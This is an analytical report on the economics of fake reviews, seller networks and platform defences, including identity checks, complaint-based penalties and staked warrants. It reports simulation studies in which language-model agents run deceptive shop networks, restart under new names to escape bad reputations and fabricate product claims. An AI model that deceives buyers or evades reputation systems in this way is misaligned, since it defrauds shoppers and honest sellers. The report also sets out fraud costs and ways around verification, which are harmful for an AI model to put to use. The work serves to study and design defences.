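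Because the average is weighted by stock, a large supply of poor numbers can pull it down. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big vendor and more than 90% of the time with another. They attributed much of the difference to virtual numbers, which many platforms now block. If a vendor charges 26 cents per attempt, including failed ones, and 21% of attempts work, each successful verification costs about $1.24. That is still cheap, and agents barely change the price because the vendors already sell through automated systems.

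A platform can partly control which country's price a ring pays. In the month before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, where other users can see an account's country from its number. There was no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where a buyer can register an account in one country and use it in another. A site that required Japanese numbers for reviews of Tokyo restaurants would raise the price of a fake reviewer from a few cents to about $5, but it would also turn away tourists who had eaten there.

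Every visit also comes from a network address, which reveals the internet provider and a rough location. Fifty accounts at one address may belong to one operator, or to students in one hall of residence. An agent needs as many addresses as a human operator would. Some of the SIM vendors also route web traffic through mobile networks to disguise its origin. A platform that blocks such an address risks blocking ordinary phone users who share it. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge study, notes that some platforms ban the address after a failed registration, so a ring that buys bad phone numbers may also lose addresses.

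The platform can also recognise a device by its fingerprint, a combination of details such as browser version, screen size and installed fonts. Software can imitate much of this at little cost, whereas a separate phone for every account is expensive. But a ring that invents fingerprints has to guess which combinations are common among the platform's real customers. A fingerprint can also be hard to get rid of. TechSpot's *Amazon blocked some shoppers from seeing reviews* (2026) mentions a customer who said that Amazon's restriction on their access followed them to other accounts and remained after they cleared their cookies and created new browser profiles. This is one forum complaint, but it suggests that Amazon was using something more durable than a cookie, perhaps the device or the address.

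Payment cards are harder to get in quantity. The platform can see which bank issued a card and whether other accounts use it. An agent can fill in a card application, but the bank still wants to know who will pay the bill, because it loses money if it gets this wrong. Amazon has required reviewers to have a card for years. IBTimes UK's *Amazon places limit on reviews in an effort to curb false feedback* reports that reviewers must have bought from Amazon with a valid payment card, and that they can post only five reviews a week of items bought elsewhere.

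Under the same guidelines, two people in one household could not review the same product, so each delivery address allows a ring only one review per product, and a shared address also links the ring's accounts. In brushing, sellers get around this limit by sending parcels to strangers. Brushing works best when the seller packs the parcels, because a marketplace's warehouse would send the real product. Agents cannot receive parcels, so somebody has to supply the addresses.

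A ring that doesn't buy old accounts has to open new ones and wait for them to age. Agents make this easier because they can keep logging in, browsing and placing occasional small orders on hundreds of accounts. The operator still has to pay for the goods, and each account needs a card and a believable device the whole time. Age requirements therefore slow down a new ring much more than one whose operator opened a stock of accounts in 2023.

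### The bill for one review

He and colleagues set out what a refunded review costs the seller. Let P be the price, m the cost of making the product, and let τ, f and c be the sales tax, PayPal's fee and Amazon's commission as shares of the price. Refunding the shopper costs the seller P(1 + τ + f), and Amazon pays the seller P(1 − c) for the order. The net cost of the review is therefore

m + P(τ + f + c) + k,

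where k is any extra cash for the shopper, usually zero. He and colleagues use an average sales tax of 6.56%, a PayPal fee of 2.9% and a commission of 8% or 15%, depending on the category.

The table applies this to a $25 kettle that costs $15 to make, at the 8% commission. The kettle's price is close to the $24 median in their study. The broker's fee is the $5 that EcomCrew paid for its test order. Recruited shoppers usually write their own text as part of the deal, but the table adds the $1 that Ott and colleagues paid their writers, so that it doesn't understate the savings from free text.

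The other column is for a site that requires no purchase, where the ring creates a fake account and uses it once. Phone verification is at the American price. The 50 cents for the network address, the device and the work of posting is a guess.

| | Purchase required, recruited shopper | No purchase required, invented account |
|---|---|---|
| Making the product | $15.00 | – |
| Sales tax, PayPal fee and Amazon's commission | $4.37 | – |
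| Broker's fee | $5.00 | – |
| Phone verification | – | $0.26 |
| Network address, device and posting | – | $0.50 |
| Text written by a person | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Total | $25.37 | $1.76 |
| Total if the text is free | $24.37 | $0.76 |
| Saving | 4% | 57% |

Each genuine sale of the kettle earns the seller $8 after Amazon's commission. On a marketplace that requires a purchase, a fake review must bring in about 3.2 extra sales to cover its cost, or about 3.0 if the text is free. That difference is unlikely to change any seller's mind. On a site that requires no purchase, free text removes more than half the cost of the review.

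Amazon's commission affects the seller's break-even point more than the cost of the text does. In a category with a 15% commission, the fake review costs $1.75 more and each genuine sale earns $1.75 less, so the seller needs about 4.2 extra sales to recover the cost of the review instead of 3.0. Honest sellers also pay the higher commission.

Some brokers charge much more than $5. In December 2020 Which? posed as a seller and approached a German company, as Walsh describes in *How a thriving fake review industry is gaming Amazon marketplace*. The company quoted about £13 for one review, £620 for 50 and £8,000 for 1,000. Other sites offered shoppers extra payments of a few pounds to more than £10. At those prices, writing the text is an even smaller share of the total cost.

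Prices on sites that don't require a purchase are harder to compare with the table. Which? found brokers selling reviews on Facebook, Google and Trustpilot from £4, well above the estimated cost of $1.76, so much of the price probably covers labour, risk and profit. Social media comments are cheaper. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index cites a test by a NATO research centre in which €10 bought 200 comments, or five cents each, so the text can't have cost much. For rings that already post short, generic praise, a language model may improve quality more than it reduces costs.

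### When it pays to own the accounts

Agents could save more money by doing the broker's work than by writing reviews. *The Fault in the Stars* (Oak and Shafiq, 2021) surveyed 38 middlemen in Pakistan and Bangladesh who recruited shoppers for Amazon sellers. The middlemen earned $4 or $5 per review, or $4.42 on average. If agents did this work for almost nothing and the broker passed on the saving, the kettle review would cost about $20 instead of $24.37.

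Most of the remaining cost is the kettle itself, which the shopper keeps as payment. One shopper told Oak and Shafiq about reselling such products for around 75% of the price and making over $300 in a month. At that rate, the kettle costs the seller $15 and is worth nearly $19 to the shopper.

A ring that controlled the reviewing account could return the kettle to the seller's stock. Amazon pays most of the price back to the seller, so the order costs only $3.64 in sales tax and commission, plus postage. If postage is $5, the ring spends $8.64 on the order, compared with $24.37 for a recruited shopper's review. Owning accounts is therefore cheaper if they cost less than $15.73 per review.

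How many reviews an account can post depends on how quickly the platform closes it. If each fake review leads to closure with probability q, an account posts 1/q reviews on average. Let A be the cost of a trusted account, including its phone number, device, card, address and history. The ring does better with its own accounts if

qA < $15.73.

The ring can afford to spend up to $157 on each account if one in ten fake reviews leads the platform to close the account that posted it, but only about $31 if one in two does. Closing accounts faster therefore makes fake accounts more expensive to use, without charging honest customers anything.

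The Cambridge index measures only the cost of phone verification, which is a small part of A. A card and a credible history probably cost far more, which would explain why brokers still give away so many products. Free review text doesn't alter this choice, but agents could alter it by keeping hundreds of accounts active for years, which reduces A.

### Does the account behave like a shopper?

A platform also records each visitor's mouse movements, the order in which they open pages and the time they spend on each. A crude script may open a product page directly and click without moving the mouse. Oak and Shafiq mention earlier work by Wang and colleagues that grouped users by clickstream, the sequence of pages they visited and things they clicked. Accounts run by the same script tend to take the same path, so they fall into one group.

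An agent in an ordinary browser can take a different path for each account. It may still leave traces, such as a pause while the model decides on the next step. But developers can change this behaviour, and fraudsters aren't the only people who want agents to look human. Users of Perplexity's Comet browser were sending it to buy things for them, and in November 2025 Amazon accused the company of disguising this automated shopping as human behaviour, according to TechSpot.

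Amazon sued Perplexity and won an injunction against its AI shopping agent in March 2026, but a federal appeals court lifted it on 4 August. The court said an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). They reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). In September the court left its ruling in place.

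The ruling came at an early stage of one lawsuit and did not decide who may post a review. But it makes honest agent traffic likely to grow, and as it grows, a platform learns less from detecting an agent. Suppose one in 20 honest orders comes from a shopper's agent, and one in 200 of all orders is a sham placed by a ring's agent. Even with a perfect agent detector, only about one in 11 flagged orders would be a sham.

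A marketplace could check reviews more closely than purchases, because an agent can buy a kettle but only the shopper who uses it has an experience to report. It could let agents buy freely and ask the account holder to confirm each review on a phone. Some honest customers would dictate a review and have an agent post it, so the marketplace should ask whether the customer approves the text instead of testing who typed it. A ring that owns the phone can also confirm reviews, but only if it keeps the phone working.

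Behavioural detectors also flag real customers as bots. In August 2026 TechSpot, drawing on reporting by Fast Company, described Amazon customers who could see only eight reviews per product and could no longer sort or filter them, because Amazon's defences against scraping, the automated copying of a site's content, had misclassified them. Fred Hall noticed the limit while researching a dehumidifier. He often reads through reviews for details about particular features, and says he uses no AI browsing or automation tools. A support agent told him he had broken the rules on extracting customers' content. Amazon restored his access several days later without explaining what had triggered the restriction.

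Sean Kaufman, who often compares competing items and reads their reviews closely, hit the same limit and waited five days. Complaints date back to November 2025, according to Android Authority. Amazon called the cases isolated and declined to say how many customers were affected, so outsiders can't calculate the error rate.

These defences were designed to detect scrapers, not fake reviewers, but the two men's experience shows how similarly genuine and recruited shoppers can behave. Oak and Shafiq found that brokers coach recruited shoppers to search, browse and pay in ways that look natural, and one shopper reported spending a lot of time reading other people's reviews before buying. Hall and Kaufman did much the same because they wanted to choose a good product.

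### Proof that an account belongs to a person

If behaviour can't separate people from agents, a platform could ask for proof that a person stands behind each account. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) examines privacy-preserving ways to do this. In a typical scheme, an issuer such as a government office checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then puts one on the applicant's phone. When the person joins a review site, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential and produces a code that is always the same for that site but different for every other site. The site can then refuse a second account without learning the person's name or tracking them on other sites.

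This would provide the trusted authority that Douceur considered necessary. An operator who wanted 50 accounts would need 50 people, no matter how many agents could run the accounts. Bans would also last, because a person whose account the site had closed couldn't open another.

Cryptography can keep a reviewer's name from the site, but the issuer still knows who holds a credential. Reviewers have to trust that the issuer and the site can't combine their records, so someone who wants to criticise a doctor or a landlord may prefer to say nothing. People without identity documents or a suitable phone couldn't post reviews at all if the site required a credential. The site could instead accept reviews without one and give them less weight, but that would treat these honest reviewers like the ring's fake accounts.

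Issuing credentials is also expensive. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gave no method for ensuring each entity gets only one identity, and that in practice someone has to check by hand or in person. The issuing authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

Even a perfect issuer can't stop people from renting out their credentials. Suppose someone rents theirs out for $20, and the resulting account posts ten reviews before the site closes it. This adds $2 to each review, raising the cost on a site without purchases from 76 cents to $2.76. A ring could still profit at the £4 that Which? found brokers charging. A site could make lending less convenient by asking for the credential again with every review. The threat of a permanent ban might also push the rent up, though people who never write reviews would have little to lose.

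The credential would barely affect the established trade in fake reviews on Amazon, because recruited shoppers are real people and would have their own credentials.

### Customers who pass every check

Checks on phones, devices, cards and behaviour work against fake or stolen accounts, but a recruited shopper is a real person using their own account, with human mouse movements.

The 36 shoppers in Oak and Shafiq's survey all had at least a bachelor's degree, and their incomes ranged from $25,000 to $230,000 a year. Most knew they were breaking Amazon's rules. The lowest earner, a graduate student, saved about $1,200 a year. At the average price of $33 in He and colleagues' data, that would be about three extra orders a month, which would hardly look unusual for a household that shops online.

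Oak and Shafiq also collected 1,600 products from brokers' lists and watched them for six weeks. Nearly half of the products kept all their reviews, and Amazon removed only 20 of the products. They then trained classifiers to tell these products from 1,600 that Amazon sold itself, using ratings, text, photographs and other public features. The best classifier had a precision of 81% on a test set in which half of the products had bought reviews. If only one in ten had, about a third of the products it flagged would have bought reviews. Oak and Shafiq expected Amazon's own detectors to do better because Amazon can also see purchase histories, browsing and network addresses, although brokers coach shoppers on some of these signals.

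Amazon says it looks for anomalies that may indicate a gift card, free product or other reimbursement, but it could trace a PayPal refund only with help from PayPal or someone involved in the deal.

The trade also doesn't seem short of recruits. Five of the businesses that Which? investigated in December 2020 had 702,000 reviewers between them, and one site claimed to have processed $8.9 million in refunds. At $33 a product, that would cover about 270,000 reviews. Higher prices for phone numbers, devices and invented accounts wouldn't have made any of those reviews more expensive. Agents that recruit and manage shoppers, however, could make future reviews cheaper.

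## Sellers who run many accounts and restart under new names

Recruited shoppers can pass every check on a reviewing account, but a marketplace can still penalize the seller whose product they praise. It can suspend the seller, hold back its money or push it down the search results. These penalties work only if the seller can't carry on under another name.

A seller network is a group of seller accounts that look independent but have one owner. A shopper who compares five offers for a kettle may be looking at five accounts run by one business, and if the marketplace suspends one account, the other four can keep selling. Whitewashing means dropping a name with a bad reputation and starting again under a new one. In exit fraud, a seller with a good record takes orders, sends poor goods or nothing at all, and leaves before the complaints can hurt sales. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*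 cites research on eBay in which sellers' negative feedback rose by 44% before they left, though some of those sellers may have been failing and shipping late rather than committing fraud.

Sellers can also buy feedback about themselves, rather than reviews of a product. Axios' *Scoop* describes Amazon's first lawsuit over this, from August 2022, which accused a Rhode Island man and his company of selling fake five-star feedback. The company's website offered to make real purchases from a client's shop and rate it. Packages ranged from $300 for ten ratings of one shop to $800 for 100 ratings across six shops. A new shop with ten good ratings no longer looks new, so bought feedback makes whitewashing easier.

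Many honest firms run several shops. A company may sell kitchenware through one and dog leads through another, with the marketplace's knowledge, and accept whatever reputation each shop earns. The number of accounts per owner is therefore weak evidence of fraud. Fraud depends on whether the owner uses the extra accounts to deceive shoppers or to escape a bad record.

### Why free names make newcomers suspect

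If sellers can change names for free, shoppers have to distrust every new seller, including the honest ones. Friedman and Resnick (2001) prove this with a simple game in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. Strangers meet in pairs each period and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A cheater who meets a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheaters earn nothing. Everyone can look up what each name has done.

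When names are permanent, players can trust newcomers and punish anyone who cheated in the previous period, but if players can change names for free, a cheat can return as a newcomer and escape the punishment. Cheating a cooperator raises a player's payoff by 1 compared with cooperating, so restarting has to reduce it by about 1, or players would gain by cheating and restarting every time.

Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes cheats. This costs the newcomer 2, because they lose 1 instead of earning 1, so it needs to happen only about half the time if players stay for many periods. The established player gains 1 each time, which leaves a net loss of about half a unit per newcomer. If a share α of the players leaves each period and the same number joins,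 average earnings per period are

V = 1 − α / (2 − α).

When players stay for ten periods on average (α = 0.1), they earn about 0.95 per period instead of 1.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people make occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than dues, under which newcomers start out distrusted. A kinder rule would trust newcomers unless somebody cheated in the previous period. But in a large market somebody cheats in almost every period, if only by mistake, so newcomers would almost never be trusted under that rule either.

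Dues on a marketplace can be lower prices, which Friedman and Resnick suggest new eBay sellers may have to accept, or a waiting period before a shop gets full access. Agents can keep a hundred new shops open through a three-month wait with little effort, but they can't make up the money that a shop loses by selling its first goods at a discount.

A marketplace could charge an entry fee instead. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a dollar matters 100 times as much to poor players as to wealthy ones, so a fee high enough to stop wealthy players from cheating and rejoining also keeps poor players out. They also propose once-in-a-lifetime names, which work much like personhood credentials. Both suit reviewers better than sellers, because one person can lawfully own several companies.

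### Linking shops to one owner

A marketplace has less reason to distrust every new seller if it can tell which ones have sold there before. It can check by comparing each new shop with the shops it has suspended.

| What two shops share | Innocent explanation | What a network needs in order to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account or tax number | One firm openly owns both | Another person or company to receive the money |
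| Address | A shared warehouse or shipping company | Another place to send goods from and take returns |
| Stock | The same wholesaler | Different goods, or a willingness to abandon unsold ones |
| Images | The manufacturer's photographs | New pictures, which software can generate |
| Listing text | The manufacturer's description | New text, which a language model can write |

Agents can easily vary images and text, so matching them across accounts will mostly catch careless sellers. Bank accounts are harder to replace because the money has to reach the owner. Other people can receive it for the owner, but each takes a share and could steal the rest or talk to investigators.

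Unsold stock can also link a seller's new shop to a closed one. A kettle seller whose shop closes with 3,000 kettles in a warehouse has to sell them somewhere or write them off. If the marketplace runs the warehouse, it has a record of who sent the kettles and can see whether a new shop claims them. Sellers avoid this trace if they hold no stock and have a supplier ship each order.

Combining traces cuts false matches sharply. Suppose a marketplace bans a seller and then receives 10,000 applications from new shops, one of them from the banned seller. If one honest applicant in 500 uses the same photographs as the banned shop, about 20 honest shops will match. If one in 500 also uses the same warehouse, and the two traces are unrelated, the expected number of honest shops matching on both is 0.04. In practice the number will be higher, because shops that sell the same goods often share a supplier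 and a warehouse. A marketplace should therefore let a matched shop explain the match before closing the shop.

### What identity laws require

The INFORM Consumers Act, which took effect in the United States in June 2023, requires marketplaces to identify their larger sellers. According to the FTC, it covers anyone who makes at least 200 sales of new goods, totaling at least $5,000, on a marketplace within 12 months. The marketplace has ten days to collect the seller's bank details, tax number and contact information, and another ten to verify them. Once a seller's revenue reaches $20,000 a year, shoppers must be able to see its name, address and contact details, with some exceptions for people who sell from home. The marketplace must suspend sellers who don't provide the required information.

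The duties apply only once a seller reaches both thresholds. A shop that sells 199 coffee machines at $200 each takes $39,800 but stays below the 200-sale threshold. A shop that commits exit fraud before its 200th sale may never face these checks. A network can also spread its sales over many small accounts, which agents make less tedious to run. The law might treat those accounts as one seller, but the marketplace would have to link them first.

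Under the Act, data that a marketplace collects solely to comply "may not be used for any other purpose unless required by law". This could stop a marketplace from using tax numbers to find banned sellers if it holds the numbers only because of the Act. Bank details are probably less of a problem, since the marketplace needs them to pay sellers.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a marketplace must obtain a trader's details before the trader can sell anything. CCPC's *The Digital Services Act*, guidance from Ireland's consumer regulator, lists a name, address, phone number, email address, copy of an identity document, payment account, trade registry number and a promise to sell only legal goods. The marketplace must then make its "best efforts" to check that the information is reliable and complete, according to the law firm Freshfields. Because the check comes before the first sale, it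 should hinder whitewashing more than the American law does.

Neither check establishes that two sellers are independent, because someone who registers five companies can submit five sets of genuine documents. The laws still make a network pay for real companies or real people to hold its accounts, and they give investigators a starting point.

Enforcement in the United States began slowly. In August 2025 two senators wrote to the FTC about an "apparent lack of action", according to Mondaq. ArentFox Schiff's *First INFORM Consumers Act Enforcement Action Results in $2 Million Penalty* describes the first case, brought the following month against the marketplace Temu. The court order required Temu to disclose who its high-volume sellers were and to give shoppers ways to report suspicious activity. It did not address whether Temu could recognise a seller who came back under a new name.

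In two counterfeiting lawsuits from 2022, Amazon said it had blocked more than 2.5 million selling accounts that it suspected belonged to bad actors, Axios reported. It is unclear from this figure how many of the accounts came from the same people trying again.

### One operator behind nine sellers

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested what a seller network can achieve when documents and new names are free. The researchers simulated a used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers over 50 rounds, in which one language model agent controlled up to nine of the sellers. All the sellers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the researchers tried three models as buyers.

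The operator's shops had only poor cars, which they advertised as better ones in styles from formal and technical to brief and casual. A poor car was worth $5,000 to a buyer, so paying $45,000 for one advertised as mint meant losing $40,000. Buyers saw five listings at a time and voted on the seller after each purchase. A seller's reputation was the share of positive votes among its last ten. When a shop's reputation fell below 0.3, the operator closed it and opened another, which started at 0.8.

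With three shops, the operator took less than 5% of the market's revenue whichever model was buying, and with nine it took 10% to 17%. Each of its shops earned less than 2% in both cases, while the three honest sellers left in the nine-shop attack took 28% to 30% each. The extra six shops might not have been worth opening if each had needed its own company and bank account.

The network did damage beyond the revenue it took. Buyers became warier as the number of deceptive shops rose, and bids fell from about ten a round to six, so about half of the 12 buyers made no bid in a typical round. The honest sellers didn't necessarily suffer, because only three of them were left and each probably sold more cars than an honest seller did in the smaller attack.

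The starting reputation of 0.8 strongly favours whitewashing. An established seller with two bad votes in its last ten would have the same score, so a new shop looked like a slightly flawed old one, and restarting raised the operator's reputation by more than half a point. If newcomers had started at 0.3, restarting would have raised it by almost nothing, but honest newcomers would have looked like frauds. Karten and colleagues used 0.8 throughout, so the results don't show how much of the operator's revenue depended on the starting score.

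Reputation scores still distinguished honest sellers, who kept nearly perfect scores, from the operator's shops, whose scores fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. But the buyers didn't consistently act on the difference. When the researchers told buyers to compare each car's price with its claimed quality and its seller's reputation, the revenue share of a six-shop network fell by about 30%.

They then trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a buyer. Its detection rate rose modestly, from 88% to 92%, even as the number of deceptive shops in training increased to about seven of the 12. The trained buyer was also cautious with honest sellers, buying from them at a rate of only 17% to 33%.

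This buyer could compare the listings it saw, but it didn't know which sellers shared an owner. No marketplace in the simulation tried to link the shops, so the experiment measures how well buyers can protect themselves when the platform does nothing. A real marketplace that found a single bank account behind all nine shops could close them together.

### Penalties that rely on complaints

A marketplace usually can't check whether a kettle is "clinically tested" or a shirt is organic, but it does receive complaints. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (July 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues designed a penalty based only on complaints. They had language models write competing product listings. Under competitive pressure, the models' fabrication rates ranged from 63% to 80%, even when they were told to be honest.

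Some satisfied customers complain by mistake, so a penalty for every complaint would hurt honest sellers. Yang and colleagues forgive a small complaint rate and punish only the excess. A seller with reputation r, between 0 and 1, and complaint rate D loses

P = c (1 + λr) max(0, D − τ)

from its reputation. Here τ is the forgiven rate, c sets the overall severity, and λ sets how much harsher the penalty is for sellers with good reputations. The harshness is meant to offset the researchers' assumption that people who trust a seller are less likely to notice a false claim and complain.

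In the experiments, τ was about 0.075 and λ about 3.6. If we set c = 1 for simplicity, a seller with a 5% complaint rate loses no reputation. At a 17.5% complaint rate, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 × 0.10 = 0.46 and drops from 5 stars to 2.7, while a seller whose reputation is already down to 0.2 loses only 0.17.

Honest sellers in the simulation kept all their sales under this rule, but lost 9% under a flat penalty without forgiveness and 4% under three established reputation formulas.

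Small sellers might not do so well in practice. If 5% of satisfied customers complain by mistake, a seller with 20 satisfied customers has about a 26% chance of getting at least two complaints. That is a complaint rate of at least 10%, which is above the threshold. A marketplace would need to wait for more sales before punishing anyone, and a network of small, short-lived shops could exploit the delay.

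The penalty protected buyers mainly by reducing liars' sales. On its own, it barely changed what the merchants wrote. They cut back on false claims only when the researchers also followed each fall in reputation with a note prompting them to reconsider what might have caused it. A dishonest operator does not have to give its agents such a note.

A liar who calculates perfectly could fabricate just enough to stay at the complaint rate that the method forgives. Yang and colleagues estimate that this would do little harm under their standard assumptions, scoring 0.023 on a scale where 1 means misleading every buyer. The harm rises to 0.125 if mistaken complaints are four times as common, and the method fails when complaints about liars become as rare as mistaken ones. Language models told to try this strategy lied too much and lost their reputations, but these were older than the models a network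 could use now.

The study leaves colluding merchants to future work, and its merchants can't restart under new names. A seller who has dropped from 5 stars to 2.7 has a strong reason to open a new shop if new shops start with a higher rating. To estimate the normal complaint rate, the method assumes that the largest group of sellers is mostly honest. That assumption fails in a market like *Agent Bazaar*'s, where one operator runs nine of the 12 sellers. A ring could also send false complaints about a competitor to push it over the threshold.

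### Staking money on a claim

Sellers can escape a bad reputation by changing names, but it is harder for them to abandon money they have already handed over. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* tests this idea in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated shop where sellers can attach a warrant to a product. A warrant is a sum of money that the seller forfeits if a buyer shows that the advertised quality was false.

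Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Sellers chose whether to make high-quality or low-quality goods and whether to advertise them truthfully. The profit on each unit is

Π = P(advertised quality) − C(true quality) − δ E(advertised quality),

where P is the price, C the production cost and E the stake. δ is 1 if a buyer successfully challenges a warrant and 0 otherwise. A high-quality product costs $4 to make and sells for $8, and its stake is also $8. A low-quality one costs $2.

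An honest seller of a high-quality product earns $8 − $4 = $4. A seller who passes off a low-quality product as high-quality earns $8 − $2 = $6 if no buyer challenges the claim, but loses $2 if one does ($8 − $2 − $8 = −$2). If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, lying earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than honesty earns once p exceeds one quarter.

In markets with reputation alone, the sellers made an average of 45.8 deceptive sales per run, about 13% of the total. With warrants available, they made 14.0, or 3%, and both buyers and sellers did better on average.

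The comparison is weaker than it looks because ratings didn't affect sales in this market. Buyers had far more money than they could spend, so every product sold in every round. Lying about everything was the most profitable plan, but GPT-4o mostly didn't do it. Sellers could also have made their false claims without a warrant and kept the full $6. The drop in deception therefore reflects how GPT-4o responds to the idea of a warrant more than what the payoffs required.

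A second experiment supports this reading. The researchers opened a channel between sellers and posted a worrying notice in it. The table shows deceptive sales per run, averaged over five runs.

| Notice | Reputation only | With warrants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Urgent debts | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Deception was lower under each of the three notices without warrants than under warrants alone. None of the notices changed a seller's payoffs, and the price-war notice described something that could not happen, because the simulation fixed all prices. Adding warrants to that notice made almost no difference, which the paper attributes to pressure on profit margins. Chance could explain part of the pattern, since there were five runs and their results varied widely.

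The simulation also let sellers reset their reputations, and they did so 10.6 times per run. When interviewers asked them to imagine having many bad reviews from past fraud, they chose to start again under a clean name 63% of the time. Every seller said it would switch to low-quality goods if the market were about to close. The questions spelled out the opportunity and offered two answers, so the responses show that GPT-4o would escape a bad reputation if offered the chance, but not that it would think of doing so unprompted.

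### Can deposits replace detection?

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* argues that warrants can make deception unprofitable even if the platform never detects it, because buyers enforce them. This would be valuable against agent networks that disguise their text, images and ownership, since a buyer who receives a defective product doesn't need to know who owns the shop. The seller also takes a loss on each false sale, so spreading sales over many accounts or planning to leave soon doesn't avoid it.

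Warrants work only if someone can check quality. In the simulation, the buyer learns the true quality immediately and the challenge always reaches the right result. In practice, a buyer can test whether a kettle switches itself off, but not whether a shirt is organic. The kettle may also fail six months later, after the seller has taken back the stake and closed the shop. Friedman and Resnick note that a bond needs a central authority to decide when someone has broken the rules. With warrants, a marketplace can stop looking for hidden networks, but it still has to judge disputes.

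Mistakes in those judgments make a new kind of fraud possible. A challenge costs $1 and pays $8 if it succeeds, so a dishonest buyer profits from challenging good products if the judge gets more than one case in eight wrong. Agents could file such challenges in bulk, including against a competitor.

Buyers must also bother to challenge. The simulated ones had nothing else to do, whereas many real customers throw away a bad $8 product and forget about it. The stake that makes lying less profitable than honesty is

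E > (C(high) − C(low)) / p.

If one deceived buyer in 50 challenges, the stake has to exceed $2 / 0.02 = $100 on a product that sells for $8. Shoppers' agents could raise that rate by comparing what arrived with what the listing promised and filing the claim. If one in two challenged, a stake of just over $4 would be enough.

Honest sellers have to be able to afford the stake. They get it back, so it costs them less than Friedman and Resnick's entry fee, but they can't use the money in the meantime. A shop that sells 100 products a month and stakes $100 on each for a month has $10,000 tied up, while its monthly sales are $800.

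Even an $8 stake can lead a small seller to stop making high-quality products. Each simulated seller had $18 to spend per round. If only production counts against this budget, as in the instructions the agents received, a seller can make four high-quality products and earn $16. If stakes also come out of the $18, the seller can afford to make and stake only one. It can spend the remaining $6 on three honestly advertised low-quality products, for a total profit of $7. It would earn $9 by making nine low-quality products instead.

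A marketplace that handles payments could reduce this burden by holding back the sale price until the buyer has had time to check the product. For the $8 product, the held payment covers the whole stake, so the seller needs no money up front but waits longer to be paid and may struggle to restock. The held payment can't cover a $100 stake, so this approach works only if a good share of deceived buyers make a claim.

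Deposits on product claims also do not deter most of the trade in fake reviews. A seller whose kettle works as described can buy 40 five-star reviews without risking the deposit. A marketplace would have to make sellers forfeit money for bought reviews too, but a buyer who receives a good kettle cannot tell that its reviews were fake.

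## What platform reports and legal cases show

Platforms have more evidence of bought reviews than shoppers do, and several large ones regularly publish figures on the reviews they remove. Lawsuits and official investigations add evidence that platforms can't collect themselves, such as payments and messages between sellers and brokers.

### What a removal count measures

Let N be the number of reviews people submit in a year, s the share that are fake, r the platform's recall, and f the share of honest reviews it removes by mistake. The number of reviews removed is

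R = N s r + N (1 − s) f.

The platform knows N and R. It doesn't know s, because the fakes it missed look honest in its records, so it can't calculate r either. It learns about f mainly when honest reviewers complain.

Trustpilot, where customers rate businesses, removed 4.5 million of the 61 million reviews submitted in 2024, or 7.4%, according to 9Colonne. In 2025 it removed 7.8 million of 70 million, or 11%, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). At least three explanations fit these numbers equally well.

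| Explanation | Fake share, 2024 and 2025 | Recall, 2024 and 2025 | Honest reviews removed, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better detection | 12%, 12% | 61%, 93% | 0%, 0% |
| More fakes | 9%, 14% | 80%, 80% | 0%, 0% |
| More mistakes | 12%, 12% | 61%, 61% | 0%, 4.3% |

Under the last explanation, Trustpilot would have deleted about 2.6 million honest reviews in 2025. The truth is probably a mixture.

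Trustpilot's software made 91% of the removals in 2025 and 90% the year before, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026). These figures don't measure recall, the share of all fake reviews that get removed. If software removes 91 fakes, staff remove nine and another 900 stay up, software has made 91% of the removals, but recall is 10%.

The split between removals by software and by staff gives a clue about why removals rose. Removals not made by software grew from about 450,000 in 2024 to 700,000 in 2025. If 12% of submissions were fake in both years, the software missed 3.3 million fakes in 2024 and 1.3 million in 2025, so the share of missed fakes that Trustpilot found by other means must have risen from 14% to 54%. If recall instead stayed at 80% and the fake share of submissions rose, Trustpilot found 29% of the missed fakes by other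 means in 2024 and 26% in 2025, so staff performed about as well as before. An increase in fakes is therefore the simpler explanation, but better software could also have shown Trustpilot's specialists where to look.

Better software probably explains part of the longer trend. UKTN's *Trustpilot* (2025) reports that the share of reviews Trustpilot removed had already risen from 6.1% in 2023 to 7.4% in 2024, when the company introduced generative AI to look for policy violations. Automatic removals grew by 53% that year, according to TechInformed. Trustpilot also says fraudsters are using AI to work on a larger scale, which would raise s.

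Trustpilot puts warnings on the profiles of businesses that persistently break its rules. In 2025 the number of active warnings rose by 20%, to 10,338, while the number of fake reviews removed rose by 73%. Either the worst offenders were each buying more reviews, or many of the additional fake reviews were on the pages of businesses that received no warning.

All of these figures are harder to interpret when a ring tries again after each removal. Suppose a filter catches a share r = 0.8 of fake reviews on submission, and agents resubmit each blocked review until a version gets through. Each success then takes r / (1 − r) = 4 failed attempts on average. A client who orders 40 reviews gets all 40, while the platform records about 160 blocked fakes and a recall of 80%. Retries therefore raise the removal count without protecting shoppers. A platform could instead measure how many of the reviews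 a client ordered stayed up, if it could find out what the client had ordered.

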